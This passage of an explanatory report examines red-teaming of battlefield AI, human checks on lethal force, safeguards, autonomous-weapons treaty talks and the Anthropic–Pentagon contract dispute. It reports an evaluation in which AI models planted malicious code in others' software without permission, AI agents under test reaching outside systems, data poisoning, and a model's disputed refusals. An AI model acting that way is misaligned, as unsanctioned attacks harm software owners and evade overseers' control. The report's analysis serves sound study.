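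The team could reach R = 2.4 by slowing the vehicle to 7 km/h at the same cost, or by cutting C to 0.15 with the same damage. A commander would want to know which, so the three parts are more useful than R alone. Bastian's slides also propose 1/R as a proxy for security risk, but a lower value means higher risk, because 1/R falls as attacks cost less or do more damage.

T in this formula is the attacker's time, so the score omits how long the defenders take to notice the attack, which can determine how much damage it does. If a corrupted tool produces 1,000 recommendations an hour and 2% of them are wrong because of the attack, it will have made five bad recommendations if the defenders notice after 15 minutes and 1,440 if they notice after three days. A red team can measure this delay by attacking without telling the operators when, provided someone stands ready to stop the exercise.

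### What a red team can't prove

A red team can find failures but cannot show that none remain. If it finds nothing, the system may be strong, or the team may have been weak, short of time or looking in the wrong place. Organisers can learn something about the team by giving it a copy of the system with a known flaw and seeing whether it finds it. In an assurance case, a failed attack supports little more than a claim about that kind of attack at that level of effort.

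Test results also can't be relied on once the model or its tools change. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) tested whether OpenAI's models would, without permission, try to plant malicious code in someone else's software project. GPT-5.5 never did, though it faced fewer test cases. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29%. A buyer who relied on GPT-5.5's clean result would have been badly wrong about GPT-6 Astra. No enemy controlled these models, but red-teaming has the same problem. The test environment also needs safeguards, because in 2026 AI agents under evaluation reached real outside systems.

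Secrecy makes the military results hard to judge. Publishing a working attack may help an enemy, and SABER's plans separate classified work from the rest. Civilian researchers face a milder version of the problem. Kurakin and colleagues note that most teams withhold their attack software for fear of misuse, so others can't repeat the tests on new models.

DARPA plans two nine-month SABER exercises, one against a driverless ground vehicle and one against a drone, both of types that could enter service within one to three years. One contractor, BAE Systems, received $3.9 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*. DARPA has published the design and the scoring formula, but by early December 2026 it had apparently published no results. Its programme page describes the operational security risks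 of battlefield AI as "largely unknown".

The driverless vehicle in SABER's plans belongs to another DARPA programme, RACER. In January 2026 DARPA declared RACER's software ready for military use after demonstrations with Army and Marine Corps units, according to Defence Blog's *DARPA completes RACER autonomous vehicle testing* (2026). The public record doesn't show whether SABER's red team had attacked RACER by then or, if so, what happened.

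## What can replace a human check, and when is removing one defensible?

Removing a human check is easiest to defend where the person had no real chance of improving the decision. The standard example is a warship under missile attack. A radar 20 metres above the water can't detect a missile flying at five metres until it is about 28 km away, because the curve of the earth hides it. The missile then takes about 90 seconds to reach the ship at 300 metres per second, or about 30 seconds at 900. In that time, the crew has to identify the missile and fire, and the interceptor has to reach it. If an officer takes 20 seconds to confirm each shot, only about 10 seconds remain for everything else against the faster missile.

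An enemy can also make approval impossible by jamming the radio link between a drone and its operator, which prevents a drone that needs permission from attacking. Armies want drones that pick their own targets because these can still attack when the link is jammed. However, jamming doesn't make the software any better at telling a bus from an army lorry.

### Judgment exercised in advance

Michael Santoro, a management professor, makes a more general case for removing the human check in *Designing Lethal Decisions*, an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute. He imagines soldiers who know only that a threat involves a white van. Most white vans are harmless, so the soldiers look at how a van moves, when it appears and what is near it. Santoro argues that if these cues are systematic enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle build them into a model. Otherwise, the soldier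 is relying on intuition under stress and fatigue. He also answers the objection that combat is too unpredictable for software. He thinks a situation too unpredictable for a model trained on extensive data will probably also be too unpredictable for one person with seconds to decide.

Santoro wants people to decide before the fighting how many missed threats to accept in order to spare civilians. Engineers would then build that balance into the system. During the fighting, operators would watch for signs that the whole system was going wrong instead of approving each shot.

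Hill and Gerras (2026), of the US Army War College, add that people who stay in a very fast chain may damage it. Suppose software sends an officer 60 recommendations an hour and the officer can review 40. After three hours, 60 are waiting, and a new one will wait 90 minutes, by which time the target may have left. Hill and Gerras expect officers to cope by approving recommendations in batches, accepting whatever the AI proposes, or changing the system's settings without permission so that fewer cases reach them. The force would still report that it had a human in the loop, but the software would be making the decisions, possibly with settings nobody had tested.

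They also suggest that an AI built to avoid harming people might choose more humanely than a person advised by software. They cite research by Shane Schweitzer and others, in which people judged job applicants as less human after hearing that an algorithm had selected them. Choosing employees is very different from choosing targets, so this is weak evidence about war.

Whether a backlog justifies removing a human check depends on who controls the pace. A ship's crew can't slow down incoming missiles, but the commanders who planned the opening attack on Iran chose how many targets to hit on the first day. An officer with a backlog of buildings to check can ask to strike fewer of them.

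Santoro's argument has a similar limit. He rightly objects to relying on an operator with "no more information than the system itself possesses", but a force can often give its reviewers separate information instead of removing them. NORAD's officers, for example, could look at the sensors directly. Good design is also not enough in the white van case, because engineers can learn which cues matter only if someone finds out what was in the vans, including the ones that soldiers let pass.

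### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Supporters of removing human checks can also point to recent human mistakes. On 22 December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at US Navy F/A-18 jets that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship missiles from the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen that had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023. One missile destroyed a jet just after its two crew members ejected. The other passed one or two plane lengths behind a second jet.

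Several sources of information had failed. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser's friend-or-foe (IFF) system broke down repeatedly on this deployment, and that the sailors on watch didn't know it was down. The ship had reduced its own radar coverage to land a helicopter, and a radar plane overhead had radar problems. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), Link 16, the network ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been down for about three hours earlier that evening. Observers on the cruiser thought all friendly aircraft had landed.

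The Navy's investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent", but concluded that people at several levels could have prevented it. The cruiser ran air defence for the carrier's group but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for crew members speaking up when they see a mistake.

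The case shows that people err, but it doesn't show that software would have done better. The IFF problem was partly a software fault that affected other ships too, and the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis, the combat system that the Vincennes also carried. With the same bad data, an automatic system might have fired at both jets, and at a third that the crew targeted but didn't fire at.

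The failure to stop firing is better evidence for automation. A military lawyer on the carrier group's staff noticed friendly tracks where the display had shown an enemy missile, and someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The officer running the watch took almost five minutes to order a hold on firing. But the two launches were about a minute apart, so even a fairly quick order might have come too late for the second jet. A program that blocked further shots as soon as a friendly track appeared could have been faster.

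### Why keep a person?

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) draws on his own mistake to argue for human judgment. In August 2009 he was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, 20 hours into a firefight. His snipers and machine-gun team reported that the enemy was closing in, and radio intercepts indicated the same. He authorised them to fire, they hit the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. He thinks an AI system that pointed out contradictions in the reports might have helped, but he opposes letting it make the decision.

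Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work over open ocean or at high altitude, where there is little to confuse a sensor. On a street in a war zone, a crouching child could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. Soldiers use context and behaviour to judge what the child intends, and he believes AI can't do this however much data it has. His own case is weak evidence for that belief, because his judgment failed even though he had excellent soldiers and several sources of information. He also doesn't compare human and AI error rates. But a force has to decide using the software it has now, so he could be right about using these weapons on a street today even if he is wrong about future software.

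Some decisions also have no correct answer that a sensor could find, such as whether a military advantage justifies the expected civilian deaths. Experts told Lyngaas that people should never hand this judgment to a machine. Santoro would reply that people can set the balance in advance, as armies already do in part when they limit expected civilian deaths. But no one can write a rule for every circumstance. If a ceasefire starts in an hour, a strike that satisfies every limit may have become pointless, and a person who knows why it was ordered can call it off.

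Accountability is harder to assess. Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision was his responsibility. When nobody approves an attack, Santoro would spread responsibility among the people who designed, bought, tested and deployed the system, using the distinctions already in military law between mistakes, negligence and intentional wrongdoing. This works well if an engineer hid a known fault, but less well if everyone followed procedure and their small choices combined to cause a disaster. Human approval doesn't guarantee accountability either, as the long delay in publishing the Minab investigation shows.

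Official assurances can leave it unclear whether a human check remains. In 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, said there is "always a human responsible for the use of force". A commander can be responsible for an attack they never approved or even knew about, so her statement doesn't rule out removing the check.

Finally, people hesitate. Annett and Giordano argue that friction in the command process used to force people to pause and reflect, and that AI reduces this friction. A pause gives new information time to arrive, and a short one would probably have saved the Tornado. Engineers can also program a delay, but a person may hesitate for a reason that no designer anticipated, as Petrov did.

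### Which errors can substitutes stop?

Annett and Giordano propose keeping human approval mandatory at set escalation thresholds, recording decisions in logs that auditors can check, and reducing autonomy as risk rises. Engineers can also add automatic safeguards, though each handles only some errors.

A second, independent kind of sensor catches mistakes that come from the limits of the first. If a radar with unrelated weaknesses wrongly confirmed 5% of the 990 false flags in the earlier example, only about 50 would remain. But radar and cameras would both confirm that the school in Minab was a building, and neither would necessarily show what people used it for.

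The second sensor also has to provide positive evidence of a threat. Patriot's computer and the crew that shot down the Tornado both treated a missing IFF reply as a sign of danger. In Iraq there were about 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. If aircraft failed to reply on 1% of those flights, there would be 40 silent friendly flights for each missile, so silence alone would be very poor evidence of an attack.

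Checks on the age of data can catch outdated records. If one military site in 200 became civilian each year, a ten-year-old record would have about a 5% chance of being wrong for that reason, and a six-month-old record about 0.25%. A block on old records that commanders couldn't waive would probably have kept the Minab school off the target list until someone looked at it again. The block wouldn't catch a new record that was wrong from the start. It would also fail if opening a file reset its date, since analysts reviewed the school's record several times without correcting it.

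A narrow operating envelope prevents a system from acting where nobody has tested it or where a mistake would be especially harmful. For instance, a ship could block automatic fire in the corridor its own aircraft use to return to the carrier. The system can still make mistakes inside the permitted area, and an enemy who learns where the corridor is can send a missile down it.

Limits on the rate and number of actions restrict how many times a system can repeat a mistake, though they don't prevent the first one. If a system can attack ten objects a minute and people need five minutes to stop it, one fault could cause 50 wrong attacks. If the system has to wait for a person after four attacks, the fault can cause at most four. Such a limit would have saved Knight Capital most of the $460 million it lost. But a limit of four would be disastrous on a ship facing 20 enemy missiles.

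Delaying an irreversible step helps with errors that clear up by themselves. Suppose a ship's software is 80% sure that a track is a missile, half of all false tracks clear up within 15 seconds, and letting a missile through is four times as bad as shooting down a friendly jet. Waiting 15 seconds is then worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of stopping a real missile by less than about three percentage points. Waiting does much less harm when the target is a building, which won't move. But a wrong label on a building won't clear up by itself, so someone has to use the delay to check it.

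Another safeguard is an automatic return to a safe state when a sensor or radio link fails. On the Gettysburg, a self-test could have warned the crew that IFF was down and disabled any automatic firing that depended on it. This safeguard doesn't work if the system fails to detect the fault or has no safe state to return to. A trading program can stop trading, but a ship that stops defending itself during an attack may sink.

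Fielding a system in stages lets a force find common errors while they can still do little harm. The software might start by making recommendations that nobody acts on, then operate in one area, and later in several. Rare errors can still go undetected. If 200 actions in the first stage produce no errors, the error rate is probably below 1.5% by the 3/n rule, but that could still mean almost 150 errors in 10,000 actions. An enemy may also hold back a deception that works until the system is widely used.

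An audit can prevent repeated errors, but not the error that reveals the problem. The same limit applies to Santoro's plan to have operators watch for problems in the system as a whole. The auditor in the earlier example needed about 800 checked cases to notice a doubled error rate, and a ship may never fire 800 interceptors. Operators would notice a sudden breakdown much sooner, but they could miss a gradual change for years.

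### When is removal defensible?

Whether removing a human check is defensible depends largely on how much time there is, whether anyone can undo the action, how many civilians or similar-looking objects are nearby, how soon the force learns about its mistakes, and how far one fault can spread. The table applies these conditions to three cases.

| Condition | Ship's missile defence | Target list prepared in advance | Nuclear launch |
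|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | Seconds to a few minutes | Days to years | Minutes, or longer if enough weapons would survive an attack |
| Can people undo it? | Rarely, once the missile is in flight | Yes, until the strike | No |
| Civilians and clutter | Few on open sea, many near airports or a carrier | Often many | Probably enormous numbers of civilian deaths |
| Feedback on mistakes | Usually within minutes | Slow and often missing | None from real use under modern conditions |
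| Spread of one fault | The ship's supply of interceptors | Thousands of targets | Possibly worldwide |

Automatic missile defence is defensible only when the ship has good evidence of an incoming attack, working IFF, up-to-date positions for friendly aircraft and no civilian traffic in the area. The system should also have been tested in similar conditions, and the crew should be able to switch it off. The Gettysburg met few of these conditions. Asking its crew to confirm each shot was not enough either, because the crew had the same bad information. If IFF or position data is unreliable, it is safer to keep friendly aircraft out of the ship's field of fire or, unless an attack is clearly under way, to require positive evidence that a track is hostile.

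When a target list is prepared in advance, the need for speed is a weak reason to remove checks, because the force usually has time to check a building, can correct the list before the strike, and decides for itself how many targets to attack. Removing the last check on whether a building is still military is therefore very hard to defend. Removing a particular reviewer may still be sensible. If a test with planted errors shows that the fifth person to read a file catches almost nothing, that person could do more good looking at new satellite images of old targets.

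The case for removing the human check is weakest for nuclear launch, even though there is little time to decide. If a state limited the chance of a false automatic launch to one in 10,000 per year, the risk over 50 years could still reach about 0.5%. By the 3/n rule, testers would need 30,000 error-free years of realistic operation to show that the system met that limit, and no one has data on how a real nuclear attack would look to a modern warning system. A state that fears losing all its weapons in a first strike has a stronger motive to automate, but a mistaken launch would be just as catastrophic.

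### Nuclear commitments and weapons law

In 2024 the United States and China jointly stated that AI systems should not have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Keating points out that despite this commitment, people can still start a war because of an AI error, as the false report about a Chinese ship showed. The US law that AI Frontiers cites has the same weakness if the person in the loop relies on a false warning.

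The rules for conventional weapons are looser. According to Lyngaas, the law makes commanders responsible for targeting decisions but places no explicit limits on where they can use AI between detection and strike. Directive 3000.09 requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Santoro thinks this wording leaves room to exercise that judgment at the design stage.

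The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants stricter rules for autonomous weapons, which its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) defines as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. It objects that the people using these weapons probably won't know who or what the weapons will strike, or when and where. It wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restricts the rest. A ship's missile defence system could probably remain legal under such a treaty, because it targets objects and operates in a limited area.

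States have discussed such rules for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC praised the group's draft for reflecting areas of growing agreement. The group adopted its final report on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript.

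The parties then met in Geneva for a five-day review conference, which ended early on 21 November 2026. A clear majority had supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording became weaker during the last night. At around 2 a.m., the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by 3:30 the delegates had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and dropped the reference to prohibitions.

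States now have two years to work out an instrument, which may or may not become binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026). The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Three days later, its president told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control (Spoljaric, *ICRC president*, 2026).

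Accounts differ on the American role. Løvold, who writes for an organisation that favours a treaty, says Russia and the United States both got the weak result they wanted. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”* reports that diplomats quoted by The Guardian blamed Russia for deliberate obstruction and said the Americans had looked for a compromise. The United States said that Trump and Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons that same week, but it was reluctant to accept a binding treaty. Because any party can block a decision, supporters may try another forum. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call to negotiate an instrument, and in 2008 states adopted a ban on cluster munitions outside the convention.

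### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A company can also set limits through its contracts. Anthropic relaxed its terms for national security customers but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to agree. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The Iran war, in which US forces reportedly used Claude, began two days later.

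On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared Anthropic's products a supply chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude them from its own systems and its contractors' work. The Pentagon argued that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the Pentagon cited as evidence Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's claim that a possible operation would violate its terms.

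Anthropic went to court under two laws. In August a federal court in California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for speaking publicly about AI policy. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the other law, two to one. The majority found the Pentagon's concern reasonable and held that the law didn't require hostile intent by the company, though the dissenting judge thought it did. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The majority still gave weight to Anthropic's role in training the model and its theoretical ability to send updates.

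Both sides have a serious argument about reliability. A commander needs to know before an operation whether a tool will work, and a refusal halfway through could leave soldiers without help. But if a model isn't reliable enough to choose targets without supervision, a contract that forbids this use prevents a more dangerous failure than a refusal. A contract that allows "any lawful use" would offer little protection, since the law sets few explicit limits on AI in targeting. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief in which 17 former officials warned that companies can't keep their commitments to safe development if the Pentagon can punish them for any safeguard it dislikes.

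A contractual ban is a limited substitute for a human check. It can keep one company's model out of autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon can buy another model. A ban on full autonomy also doesn't ensure that an officer who approves Claude's recommendations has enough time to examine them.

Anthropic has asked all the judges of the Washington appeals court to rehear the case. The government urged them on 18 November to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.
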